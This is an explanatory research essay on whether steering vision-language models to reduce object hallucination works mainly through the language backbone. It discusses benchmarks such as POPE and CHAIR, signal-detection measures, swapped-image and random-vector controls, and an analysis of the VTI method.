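# Whether steering a vision-language model acts mainly through its language backbone

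## What a vision-language model is, and three senses of steering it through language

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. It can describe a photograph, read a chart or answer a question about a scene. Most current VLMs combine two networks that were first trained separately. The vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors, and the language model, called the language backbone, processes those vectors together with the input text and generates the answer.

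Vision-language models (VLMs) often name things that are not in the picture. Steering tries to reduce these errors by changing the model's internal activations or output scores while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Many such edits lower the measured error rate, but an edit can do this without improving how the model uses the image, simply by making it say "no" more often or stop sooner. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that steering a VLM mostly means steering its language model. That suspicion is still vague, and making it precise requires some knowledge of where the network combines image and text information.

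### From photograph to answer

A user shows a vision-language model a photograph of a kitchen with an oven, a sink and a bowl on the counter, but no fork, and asks, "Is there a fork?"

The vision encoder divides the photograph into patches and computes a feature vector for each. In LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, this gives 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, according to the summary in *X-LLaVA* (2024). The backbone cannot take these as they are, since its word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at its input) are longer, 5,120 numbers in this case. A connector does the conversion. For the original LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single learned matrix:

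H = W · Z

Here Z holds the encoder's features and H holds the converted vectors. The Qwen3-VL models (Qwen, 2025) instead use a small two-layer network that also merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one vector. Both methods produce a row of image tokens, which are positions in the backbone's input that each carry the features of one part of the image.

The backbone receives one sequence, typically the image tokens followed by the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, describes the image vectors as put into the context like the embedding of any other token. In every layer, attention then mixes information from other positions into each position, and a feed-forward network transforms each position by itself. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) point out in *CASA* that the same attention weights process both image and text tokens.

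In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If the photograph comes before the question, the image tokens' hidden states (their vectors at a given layer) are therefore identical whether the user asks about a fork or a sink. The word "fork" can attend to the image tokens that cover the counter. The last position can attend to every token, and the final layer turns its hidden state into a score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary. The yes/no margin is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and the model answers "yes" when it is positive.

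An image token at layer 20 is no longer plain encoder output, because twenty layers of a language model have changed it. The encoder and backbone are even less separate in Qwen3-VL, which adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the hidden states of the first three backbone layers, a scheme called DeepStack. Part of the image information therefore enters after the backbone has started processing.

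In cross-attention designs, the backbone processes only text tokens, and extra layers add information from the image features to those tokens' hidden states. Early vision-language transformers such as ViLBERT and LXMERT made this pattern popular, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) recounts, and the later Flamingo used it while leaving most of its language model's weights fixed. In the standard form, the image features never enter the token stream, and no layer updates them. Llama-3.2-Vision, a more recent example, has 8 cross-attention layers out of 40, according to *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Such models have no image-token positions in their text stream where a vector could be added. However, Böhle and colleagues call token insertion the dominant paradigm, and most steering work assumes it.

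The order of training also matters. LLaVA's backbone, Vicuna, was a finished chat model before it received any images. Liu and colleagues first trained only the connector matrix W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained W and the backbone together on 158,000 instruction examples. The encoder stayed frozen throughout. If this training made LLaVA more inclined to say that a kitchen contains a fork, that inclination must therefore sit in the connector or the backbone, although the encoder could still cause a different error by failing to represent a fork that is in the image. The same inference does not hold for Qwen3-VL, because its developers trained all three parts jointly after a first stage on the connector alone.

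### Adding a vector

The basic steering operation is an addition:

h' = h + αd

Here h is a hidden state, d is the steering vector (a direction in the same space), and α is a number that sets the steering strength. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) uses the same formula with v in place of d, and its vector has 4,096 entries.

Applying a steering vector requires choosing a layer, a position and a strength. The layer determines how much computation happens before the vector is added and how much happens after. The position determines which tokens receive the vector: all image tokens, all text tokens, only the last token, or each new token as the model generates it. A strength α that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large damages the output. Shi and colleagues also warn that steering against hallucinated objects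 can make the model so conservative that it leaves out things it should mention.

The direction d usually comes from paired examples. One runs the model on a set of wanted cases and a matching set of unwanted ones, records the hidden states at the chosen layer, and takes the average difference:

d = average of h(wanted) − average of h(unwanted)

In the kitchen example, the wanted text might be a caption that lists the oven, sink and bowl, and the unwanted text might be the same caption with a fork added. Other methods start from pairs of prompts that express a target behaviour and its opposite. *SteerVLM* (Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed subtraction with a small trained module that uses such a pair to compute an adjustment for each token. The adjustment is applied in the language part of the model, after the image features have passed through the connector.

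Subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets. If captions with invented objects also tend to be longer or more confidently phrased, d contains length and confidence as well. If both captions in a pair follow the same photograph, the hidden states at the image tokens are identical in the two runs, because attention only runs backward. Their difference is therefore zero, and all of d comes from text positions. It may still carry some information about the image, since the hidden state at a text position can reflect that "fork" fits badly with the content of the image tokens, but it cannot record how the image itself should look.

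### Language priors, and two ways of counting invented objects

Object hallucination means naming, or affirming the presence of, an object that is not in the image. The commonly suspected cause is the language prior, which is what the model would tend to output from text and stored knowledge alone. For example, a model might name a fork in a photo of a kitchen where none is visible, because kitchens usually have forks.

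The idea goes back to *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). In one example, a captioning model produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a plate with no fork. Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict each next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. For the last word, the text model ranked fork first, then spoon, then bowl. When they took a captioning model apart piece by piece, the variants that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text model's predictions, while those that hallucinated less made errors closer to the image model's. This correlation comes from a handful of variants of one small recurrent network, so it is rather weak evidence about today's VLMs, but Liu, Zhong and colleagues still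 attribute object hallucination to over-reliance on text-centric priors.

A language prior can also come from training on images. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that in four early VLMs, roughly half of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten most frequent object types in MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. Those models had learned to follow visual instructions largely on MSCOCO images. A model can thus form a habit of saying "dining table" while learning to describe pictures, and the habit still counts as a language prior if it operates regardless of the picture.

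Li and colleagues also introduced POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Half of the questions concern objects that are present, and half concern absent objects chosen by one of three procedures. Random sampling might pick a surfboard for the kitchen photograph. Popular sampling picks objects that are frequent in the whole dataset, and adversarial sampling picks objects that often occur together with those in the photograph, such as a fork. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), the full benchmark draws 500 images from each of three datasets and uses six questions per image under each procedure, for a total of 27,000 questions.

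POPE scores depend heavily on how often a model answers "yes". In the adversarial setting on MSCOCO, Li and colleagues found that the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1 percent of questions and was right on 50.8 percent. Another model, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" every time and scored 50 percent on accuracy and 66.7 on F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) without using the images. Current models are far from that extreme. The five in the dual-pathway study by Liu and colleagues had hallucination rates between 12.6 and 15.9 percent on adversarial questions. Scores also depend on the balance of the question set. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), which tests a hallucination detector on POPE, adds a second set with one present and three absent objects per image, where a model that always answered "no" would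 be right three times out of four.

For free descriptions the standard measure is CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues. A script maps the words of each caption to 80 object types and checks them against the objects known to be in the image. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, and CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. Suppose a model writes two captions for the kitchen photograph:

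- "A kitchen with an oven, a sink, a bowl and a fork."
- "A kitchen with an oven and a sink."

One of the two captions contains a hallucinated object, so CHAIR-S is 1/2, or 50 percent. One of the six objects mentioned across the captions is hallucinated, so CHAIR-I is 1/6, or about 17 percent. If an edit shortens the first caption to "A kitchen with an oven," both scores fall to zero. But the model is no better at telling whether a fork is present, and it no longer mentions the bowl. Recall, the share of objects present that the captions mention, drops from 5/6 to 3/6. A CHAIR score is therefore hard to interpret without recall or caption length.

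Prompt wording alone can change CHAIR scores substantially. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", CHAIR-S rose from 32.7 to 62.7 and the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words. Recent evaluations tend to ask for detail. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, requests a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens, which leaves room for a steering vector to change the caption's length.

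### Three claims that can come apart

A VLM produces all its text through its language backbone, so every edit trivially acts through language, even one deep inside the vision encoder. The claim that steering acts mainly through the backbone therefore needs a narrower meaning that could be false, and there are at least three.

- **Location:** the edit changes activations or scores in the language backbone, not in the vision encoder.
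- **Content:** the vector encodes a verbal or answering tendency ("say no", "be brief", "hedge"), not visual content such as the look of a fork.
- **Independence:** the effect on the output stays the same when someone removes the image or replaces it with another.

The simplest edit, subtracting 1 from the yes/no margin on every question, satisfies all of them. With invented numbers, the margin for the forkless kitchen falls from 0.4 to −0.6, which changes a wrong "yes" to a right "no". For a second kitchen, with a fork half hidden under a cloth, it falls from 0.7 to −0.3, and a right answer becomes wrong. For a plain grey rectangle, it falls by the same amount, from 0.2 to −0.8. Accuracy can still rise on a benchmark where the model starts out with too many wrong "yes" answers.

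An edit can be made in the language backbone and still have visual rather than linguistic content. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, took pairs of photographs that differ only in the colour of one object, such as a red bus and a blue one. They replaced the features at the image tokens covering that object with those from the other photograph. This edit has the form of the steering formula, with the difference between the two versions' features as d. In the original DeepStack model, swapping only the features that enter after the first few backbone layers changed 63 percent of answers about the object's colour. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, swapping those later features changed none of the answers, but swapping features at the backbone's input changed 65 to 74 percent. Across 128 edits, at most four answers about an untouched control object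 changed in any condition. A general push towards the word "blue" would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Image-token positions in the backbone can evidently carry visual content about a particular object, so an edit there may change the information available to the model, not merely how it answers.

The same kind of edit also shows how a vector's content could be visual even if its effect doesn't depend on the image. Suppose we subtract the features of a counter without a fork from those of the same counter with one, then add the difference at the matching image tokens of a grey rectangle. The model might well answer "yes" when asked whether there is a fork. If it did so as readily as when the same edit is made to a photo of a real kitchen, the effect would be independent of the image, but the vector's content would still be clearly visual because it carries the image features of the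 fork.

A verbal vector can fail the independence claim just as easily. Suppose d comes from written instructions alone, "check the picture before answering" minus "answer from what you know about kitchens". Adding d could still make the question's tokens draw more on the image tokens. The margin would then fall for the forkless kitchen, rise for the kitchen with the hidden fork, and hardly move for the grey rectangle. Conversely, a vector added in the vision encoder that shifts the features of every photograph in the same way might lead the backbone to answer "no" more often whatever the photograph shows. That edit would satisfy the independence claim but fail the location claim.

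The hardest case to classify is a single learned vector added at all image-token positions inside the backbone. Its position suggests that it acts on visual information, but it is the same at every image token, so it cannot mark where an object is or is not. Later text tokens attend to those positions and can pick up a general signal to name fewer objects. Shi and colleagues optimise such a vector on a single image to make a good caption more probable (two giraffes on a hillside, in their example) and a hallucinated one less probable (a giraffe and an ostrich). This part of the objective concerns words. A second term, which is visual at least in origin, keeps the vector close to an anchor computed by taking the image embeddings of the original photograph and subtracting those of a picture that an image generator draws from the model's own caption. The location claim holds for the resulting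 vector, but it is unclear whether the content claim does.

The preliminary scores do not settle the question either. A vector from one randomly chosen image, applied to 500 others, lowered CHAIR-S from 53.0 to 51.4 on average, but the spread of 3.1 is larger than that gain. Vectors fitted to each image separately lowered it to 47.8. Recall fell only from 81.0 to 80.1 in both cases, so the model did not simply stop listing objects. The fitted vectors' advantage suggests that something specific to the image or its caption helps, but it could equally come from the wording of each image's caption. Distinguishing these explanations requires running the same vector with the photograph replaced.

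## How to test whether a steering effect depends on the image

Let m(v, q) be the yes/no margin that an unsteered model gives for question q about image v. Steering changes this margin by some amount δ(v, q), so the steered margin is

m(v, q) + δ(v, q)

If the independence claim is true, the steering effect δ does not change with the image v. Measuring accuracy on a benchmark such as POPE cannot test this, because a constant δ can also raise accuracy.

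### How a constant shift raises accuracy

In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions, 100 about objects that are present and 100 about objects that are absent. It says "yes" for 90 of the present objects and 30 of the absent ones, so 90 + 70 = 160 answers are right, or 80 percent. Subtracting the same constant from every margin changes an answer from "yes" to "no" wherever the margin was positive but smaller than the constant. If this happens for 6 present objects and 18 absent ones, the model now says "yes" for 84 and 12, so 84 + 88 = 172 answers are right, or 86 percent.

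Wrong "yes" answers have fallen by more than half, but the model is no better at telling present objects from absent ones. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen present object gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen absent one. Subtracting the same number from both margins doesn't change which is higher, so the AUC stays the same.

The balance of the answers has improved. *HallusionBench* (2023), a diagnostic test suite for VLMs, includes two measures of this. The first is the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions for which "yes" is right, which goes from +0.10 to −0.02 in the example. The second is the share of wrong answers that are "yes", which goes from 0.75 to 0.43, where 0.5 means that the errors are balanced.

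A direct test is to replace δ with its average over all questions and score the model again. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three methods that adjust output scores. Two of the methods became more accurate when δ was the same for every question.

Signal detection theory has standard names for the two things that accuracy mixes. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates the two cases, and the criterion is how much evidence it takes to produce a "yes". A stricter criterion lowers the false-alarm rate at the expense of the hit rate, as *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains for human observers. The usual estimates are

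d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of present objects that the model affirms, F is the share of absent objects that it affirms, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better separation, and a positive c means a reluctance to say "yes". For a sense of scale, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses both measures to test whether VLMs recognise individual animals, equates a d′ of 1 with 69 percent balanced accuracy and a d′ of 2 with 84 percent.

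Many steering studies could report d′ without extra experiments, but d′ can change even when the ranking of objects does not. In the invented example, it rises from 1.81 to 2.17 with the ranking unchanged. A constant shift in the margins leaves d′ unchanged only if the margins of present and absent objects follow normal distributions with equal spread. The AUC does not require this assumption, so it is the safer measure whenever the margins are available.

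In *FearCaut-Qwen*, for example, Zhou (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B grade earthquake-damaged buildings from photographs. The model labelled only 10 of 37 unsafe buildings unsafe, with no false alarms among the other 28. Zhou then added a "fear" vector in layers 22 to 24 of the backbone. The vector was the average difference between the model's hidden states for frightening and for neutral photographs, none of which showed structural damage. The steered model labelled 28 of the 37 buildings unsafe, with 10 false alarms. The average F1 over the three safety grades rose from 0.38 to 0.56, but the criterion c fell from 1.35 to −0.16 and the sensitivity d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. Most of the gain in recall therefore seems to come from a greater tendency to answer "unsafe". I would not read much into the fall in d′, because its starting value depends on the correction Zhou applied to a false-alarm rate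 of zero.

One of Liu and colleagues' baselines, which steered InternVL3-8B along the direction of a trained probe, had a less favorable tradeoff. It lowered the hallucination rate on test questions by 11.0 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. Steering must therefore have removed more correct "yes" answers than incorrect ones.

A higher AUC would not prove that the model uses the image better either, because δ can vary with the question without depending on the image. For example, a vector might lower the margin by 2 for "fork" and "dining table" but leave it unchanged for "giraffe". On POPE's popular and adversarial questions, where the absent objects are the expected ones, this shift could rank present objects above absent ones more often even if it were the same for every image. Ruling this out requires asking the same question about different images.

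### Steering with and without the image

The simplest design of this kind has four runs for each question: unsteered and steered, each with and without the image. Write m(s, v) for the steered margin with the image, m(0, v) for the unsteered one, and ∅ for no image. The interaction term is

[m(s, v) − m(0, v)] − [m(s, ∅) − m(0, ∅)]

The interaction is the difference between the effect of steering with the image and its effect without the image. If the two effects are equal, the interaction is zero and the steering effect does not depend on the image.

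In the kitchen example, the invented margins for the question "Is there a fork?" are 0.4 for the kitchen without a fork, 0.7 for the kitchen with a half-hidden fork, and 0.2 for no image. The table shows how much each of three hypothetical vectors changes these margins.

| Vector | Kitchen without fork | Kitchen with fork | No image | Interaction (without fork, with fork) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0, 0 |
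| B | −1.3 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −1.2, +0.9 |
| C | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.0, −1.0 |

Vector A is again the constant shift. Vector B works as a hallucination remedy should, taking the margin to −0.9 when the image has no fork and to 1.5 when it has one. Vector C has a large interaction but is useless for telling the kitchens apart. It makes the model answer "no" whenever there is an image, perhaps because it acts on image tokens regardless of their content.

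A nonzero interaction is therefore not enough. Its value has to differ between images that show the object and images that don't. If v₊ is the kitchen with the fork and v₋ the kitchen without it, subtracting one interaction from the other gives

δ(v₊, q) − δ(v₋, q)

The no-image terms cancel in this difference, so measuring it requires no blank image, only two photographs with opposite answers to the same question. The difference is 2.1 for vector B and zero for A and C. In this test, called the swapped-image control, the unsteered model's answer should follow the content of the image, and a vector that improves the model's use of the image should widen the gap between the two margins. Pairs that differ in just one object are best, because any other difference between the photographs might also affect δ.

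The closest existing test I know of is text-only. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether using a tool is wise in a given situation. Many of their questions form pairs with the same tool but opposite answers. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one. A model that ignores the state of the room gives both questions the same margin, whereas a merely permissive model may say "yes" to both but still gives the dry room the higher margin. Replacing the description of the room with a photograph would turn this into a test for VLMs.

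### What can distort these comparisons

If the question is whether an image contains a fork, a blank grey image gives the model strong evidence that there is no fork, rather than no evidence either way. A model trained on few blank images may also respond to them oddly. Deleting the image tokens avoids these problems, but it shortens the sequence and leaves a question about an image that isn't there.

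Damaging an image can itself bias a model's answers. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to fewer POPE questions when its images were heavily perturbed. The share fell from 39.2 to 28.2 percent on randomly sampled MSCOCO questions and from 54.0 to 41.3 percent on adversarial GQA questions. If a researcher used such an image for ∅, the second bracket would measure steering in a model already biased towards "no". It is reasonable to try several replacements, such as a grey image, noise, deletion and an unrelated photograph, and to distrust an interaction that appears with only one of them.

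An interaction measured in probabilities can be an artifact, because probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Suppose the margin is 5 with the image and 0 without it, and steering subtracts 1 from both. The interaction in margins is zero. But the probability of "yes" falls from 0.993 to 0.982 with the image and from 0.50 to 0.27 without it, an interaction of about 0.22 that comes entirely from the shape of the curve. Counting changed answers has the same problem, since an answer changes only if its margin was already close to zero.

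Margins are better, but they can still mislead. *Represented but misread* (2026) manipulated the response bias of text-only language models and measured how far their log-odds moved on each text. In base models the shift was nearly uniform across texts. In most of the post-trained versions it was much larger and varied considerably from text to text, and the log-odds also had a larger overall scale. A manipulation of bias alone can therefore produce an uneven shift. In VLMs, a nonzero interaction may partly reflect a difference in scale between image and no-image runs. Comparing AUCs on fixed questions is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses only the order of the margins.

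Strong steering can also make a model give almost the same answer for every image, and then no interaction between steering and image can appear. When Zhou applied a "sadness" vector in an emotion-recognition task, the model answered "sadness" for at least 98.6 percent of images at every positive strength. Zhou therefore discarded any strength at which one emotion made up more than 80 percent of the answers, or at which balanced accuracy fell below 85 percent of its starting value.

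**A null result needs a sensitivity check.** An interaction near zero may mean that the effect ignores the image, or that the test is too noisy to detect what is there. Bendre and colleagues faced this problem with a related test. They took questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered "yes" and asked whether the shift pushed hallucinated answers towards "no" more than correct ones. For one method the result was close to chance. To see whether the test could have found anything, they built an artificial shift that was selective by design:

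δ_oracle = −(1 − p₊)

Here p₊ is the probability that the object is present, as estimated by a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states. This shift is close to zero for objects that are probably present and close to −1 for those that are probably absent. It scored about 0.89 on the same test, where chance is 0.5. Bendre and colleagues then added progressively smaller selective shifts to the methods' own shifts, and the test still detected components 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' shifts. That makes their null result much more convincing than the near-chance score alone would. In the two-by-two design, one can likewise add a small shift that is known to depend on the image and find the size at which the interaction becomes detectable.

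### Random vectors of equal size

Any large enough disturbance of a network's hidden states will change its output, so the usual control is to add random vectors with the same norm as the learned one. If they work just as well, the learned direction has no special role.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that random directions reduced bias about as much as learned steering vectors in two text-only language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. It tested four families of cognitive bias, including moving an estimate towards a misleading example and preferring whichever option comes first. At a strength of 1.5, the learned vectors lowered the share of biased answers by 11.6 to 13.0 percentage points. Huang and colleagues then tried 100 random directions of the same length on 50 items per family, and the average reductions ranged from 8.7 to 14.5 points. None of the eight comparisons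 (four families in two models) showed a statistically significant difference, and the random directions did better in three. Directions orthogonal to the learned ones also gave statistically indistinguishable results, and a vector learned for one family worked about as well on the others.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the learned directions capture something about bias, because they reduced it 1.6 percent more overall than the random directions did. That conclusion seems too strong, given that the random directions reduced bias more in three of eight cases. Their other suggestion, that almost any sufficiently large perturbation lowers the score, fits the data better. Large perturbations may do this by damaging the model, because a count of biased answers can fall when a model stops giving coherent ones. CHAIR has the same weakness, since a gibberish caption contains no hallucinated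 objects. In a preliminary sweep, accuracy on ten easy factual questions ("What is the capital of France?") dropped to zero at strengths of 1.0 and above. Some later settings at higher strengths kept about 60 percent, so it's unclear how badly the models were damaged at 1.5.

Random directions do not always have this effect. In Zhou's building task, neither a random vector of equal length nor a "happiness" vector significantly changed the recall of unsafe buildings. Dong and colleagues trained four language models to imitate steered copies of themselves. This moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, whereas a random direction of equal length did not move the criterion. The direction mattered in both studies, but the main effect was still on the criterion. A larger effect than random vectors produce is therefore no evidence that steering depends on the image, because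 a vector that pushes the model to answer "no" would easily produce one too.

A random vector is a fairly weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so it has almost no component along the direction that separates "yes" from "no". Stronger controls are a vector built in the same way from unrelated or shuffled examples, the learned vector with its sign reversed, and a constant tuned to give the same share of "yes" answers. The constant is the most informative of these for testing whether the effect is independent of the image.

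### Confining the edit, and matching caption length

Applying the same vector only at the image tokens, only at the question's tokens or only at the last position can show where the effect comes from. Some of these edits leave little room for the image by construction. After the final layer, the model computes each word's score from the hidden state h at the last position and an output vector u for that word. Adding αd there changes the margin by

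α d · (u_yes − u_no)

apart from a rescaling by the network's final normalisation. No image appears in this expression. The same addition at an early layer can alter which image tokens the later layers attend to, so its effect may vary with the photograph. One should also match the total size of the edits. A vector added at LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens is a far larger intervention than the same vector at a dozen question tokens.

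Locating the stage where steering acts does not show whether the effect depends on the image. In Zhou's system, the model first wrote a damage report from the photographs, then chose a safety grade from the report and some retrieved cases. Steering only the first stage reproduced 94.4 percent of the full effect. The vector may have changed what damage the model detected in the photographs, or it may have made the model write a more alarming report about any building. Running the steered first stage with swapped photographs could distinguish between these explanations.

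Free descriptions have no single margin to measure, and caption length becomes the main confounder because some vectors shorten captions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unsteered captions average 90 words with a CHAIR-S of 50, and steered captions average 60 words with a CHAIR-S of 35. Cutting the unsteered captions at 60 words might lower their score to 37. Length alone would then account for 13 of the 15 points of improvement, leaving only 2 to be explained by some other effect of steering.

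Truncation is a crude match, since a caption cut off at 60 words differs from one written to be short. A second comparison could prompt the unsteered model for shorter captions. Recall should also be matched, or at least reported, because a model can keep its captions the same length but fill them with vague phrases that name no objects. Any gain that remains could still come from a general shift toward safer words, so the swapped-image control applies here as well. After the swap, the steered caption should mention the objects in the new image and drop those in the old one.

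### When correcting a bias is legitimate

Steering can be useful even if its effect doesn't depend on the image. If a model says "yes" too readily, shifting its threshold removes real errors, and a user who gets fewer false statements may not care whether the image played a part. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats an overly liberal criterion as a cause of hallucination separate from missing knowledge. Zhou argues that overlooking an unsafe building can do far more harm than an unnecessary inspection, so a model that flags only 10 of 37 unsafe buildings has its threshold in the wrong place even if it never raises a false alarm.

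I think this reply is right as far as it goes. In the example with 200 questions, the shift removes 18 wrong "yes" answers and costs 6 right ones, which is a good trade for most purposes. But whether it is good depends on the questions. If a share p of them concern objects that are present, accuracy changes by

0.18 (1 − p) − 0.06 p

which is positive only while p is below 0.75. It also depends on where the model starts. Dong and colleagues found that their shift towards acting raised accuracy where a model had been too conservative and lowered it where it had been too permissive, and Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern when contrastive decoding pushed LLaVA towards "yes". A bias correction tuned on one benchmark may therefore do harm on the next, while better use of the image should help on both.

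If steering only moves a threshold, it should also be compared with simpler ways of moving it. For yes/no questions, one can add a constant to the margin between "yes" and "no", tuned on some labelled examples, without changing the hidden states. Free descriptions have no single number to adjust in this way, so a steering vector may be more practical there.

Zhou is one of the few to have compared steering with simply lowering the decision threshold. Zhou lowered the cut-off on the unsteered model's probabilities until it made 38 "unsafe" calls, as many as the steered model. Average F1 was 0.38 with the lower cut-off and 0.56 with steering, and the corresponding d′ values were 0.53 and 1.03. These d′ values mean that 25 of the 38 calls were right with the lower cut-off and 28 with steering. A difference of three buildings is too small to show that the vector did more than move the threshold,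 even though the d′ values seem to favour steering clearly.

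## Hallucination vectors in the encoder and the decoder, and their effect on caption length

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI) in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*. VTI adds vectors in both the vision encoder and the language backbone, and they measured the effect of each set of vectors alone. The method is useful for studying how much of the improvement from steering on free descriptions is due to shorter captions.

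### How VTI builds its vectors

For the visual half of VTI, Liu and colleagues began by adding mild noise to images and measuring how much the encoder's features changed. Most barely changed, but about 15 percent varied considerably. Averaging the features of many noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, and more copies reduced it further, whereas noise without averaging increased it. Averaging over copies of every new image would be slow and would lose detail, so VTI uses fixed vectors intended to reproduce the effect of averaging.

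For one image, the construction makes 50 copies, each with a different random set of patches masked. At every encoder layer and position it computes

Δ = average of h(masked copies) − h(original image)

Repeating this for 50 images gives 50 differences per layer and position. VTI keeps only their first principal direction, along which they vary most, to discard whatever is peculiar to a single image. At run time, it adds this direction, multiplied by a strength α, at every position in every encoder layer.

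The mask ratio is 0.99, which leaves about six of an image's 576 patches visible in each copy. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of masking "a few patches". If the ratio is taken literally, the vector moves a photograph's features part of the way towards those of an almost completely hidden photograph.

The textual half of VTI uses 50 images, each with a true caption and a hallucinated one. GPT-3.5 proposed objects that often occur with those in the true caption, and the hallucinated caption includes at least one of them. VTI runs the model on the image with each caption, records the hidden states at the last token, and subtracts the hallucinated state from the true one. It then multiplies the first principal direction of these differences by a strength β and adds the result at every backbone layer.

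Taking a vector from the last token is risky because the model is about to stop there. In the one pair that Liu and colleagues print, the true caption has about 130 words and the hallucinated one about 80. The difference between their final states may therefore include something like a signal that the caption is long enough to end, along with whatever separates true from false. However, we can't tell from one pair whether the other 49 differ in length in the same way.

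### Each half alone, and both together

Liu and colleagues tested the vectors on detailed descriptions of 500 MSCOCO images. InstructBLIP, the second model in the table, is another early VLM with a frozen language model.

| Model and edit | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unsteered | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, vision only | 43.2 | 12.7 | 78.6 | 93.4 |
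| LLaVA-1.5, text only | 41.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 76.8 | 93.8 |
| InstructBLIP, unsteered | 54.0 | 18.1 | 71.1 | 115.3 |
| InstructBLIP, vision only | 49.1 | 12.1 | 72.5 | 104.2 |
| InstructBLIP, text only | 48.7 | 14.2 | 72.1 | 98.7 |
| InstructBLIP, both | 43.4 | 11.8 | 70.1 | 105.8 |

The paper gives the cap on caption length as 512 tokens in one place and 64 in another. Only the 512-token cap is compatible with these mean lengths.

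The encoder edit lowers hallucination nearly as much as the text edit, whereas it should do little by comparison if steering worked mainly through the language backbone. On LLaVA-1.5, the encoder edit lowers CHAIR-S by 7.8 points, against 10.0 for the text edit, and on InstructBLIP by 4.9 against 5.3. With 500 captions, each CHAIR-S value has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither comparison establishes that the text edit is better. On InstructBLIP, the encoder edit alone lowers CHAIR-I by 6.0 points, and both edits together lower it by 6.3.

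The CHAIR-S gains are also nearly additive. On LLaVA-1.5, the two separate gains sum to 17.8 points, and the combined edit gives 15.2. On InstructBLIP, the sum is 10.2 and the combined gain is 10.6. The combined edit used a weaker visual vector, with α at 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the same β of 0.4. If halving α halves the visual gain, the expected total on LLaVA-1.5 is only 13.9.

The effects of the two vectors can add up even if both work through the same mechanism, so additivity doesn't show that the encoder and the backbone cause separate hallucinations, each removed by its own vector. For example, both edits might make the model less likely to name any object it is unsure of, one by slightly altering the image features and the other by altering the hidden states of the text. Comparing the captions one by one would be more informative. If the two vectors corrected different captions, that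 would suggest different mechanisms, while a large overlap would suggest a common one.

MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 image questions in eight categories with answers graded by GPT-4, provides some evidence that the two vectors have different effects. Liu and colleagues report that the visual vector helped more with recognising and comparing attributes, and the textual vector with counting and with questions about absent objects. This is roughly what one would expect if the visual vector changed visual content. But each category has only 12 questions, so a couple of answers can reverse the ranking.

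### Stable features and attention to the image

Liu and colleagues also masked, blurred, brightened or distorted the images and found that the encoder's features varied less with the visual vector in place. They take this as a sign that the vector has the same effect as averaging.

Adding the same vector to the features of every distorted copy shifts them all equally, so it cannot reduce their variance at the layer where it is added. Any reduction has to come from later processing, likely from normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size before a layer processes it. If the added vector is large, this rescaling shrinks everything else in the state, including the differences between copies. That would make the features more stable, but it could also shrink the differences between the features of a fork and those of a spoon.

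The encoder edit seems to preserve most of the image information. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the features, was only about 62 percent accurate on plainly averaged features, whereas the visual vector reduced the variance without much loss of accuracy. Recall also rose from 75.2 to 78.6, which is evidence against the idea that the vector merely hides part of the image. These results don't establish that greater stability caused the lower hallucination rate.

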